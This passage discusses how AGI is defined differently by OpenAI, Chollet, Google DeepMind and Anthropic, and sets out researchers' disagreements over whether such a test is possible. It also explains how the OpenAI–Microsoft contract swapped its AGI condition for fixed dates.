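Huxiu lists four definitions of AGI in use: OpenAI's is about economic value, Chollet's about efficient learning, Google DeepMind's about a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's about speeding up research. A model could meet any one of these without meeting the others. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

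Even if Bach and Agüera y Arcas agreed about how much text a model reads and how many tasks it does, they would still disagree about whether it is an AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar problem in the Nature Comment, which switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. Ng, by contrast, disagrees with the Comment partly about a fact, namely how well models cope with work they haven't practised. Marcus and Brockman may also disagree about how often Astra would fail in a long, open-ended job. Researchers can investigate both questions without using the word AGI.

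OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained terms that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so the companies needed some way to decide whether it had. According to Huxiu, they have since replaced that condition with fixed dates, which is why Brockman could call AGI a spiritual concept without having to say what would count as reaching it.
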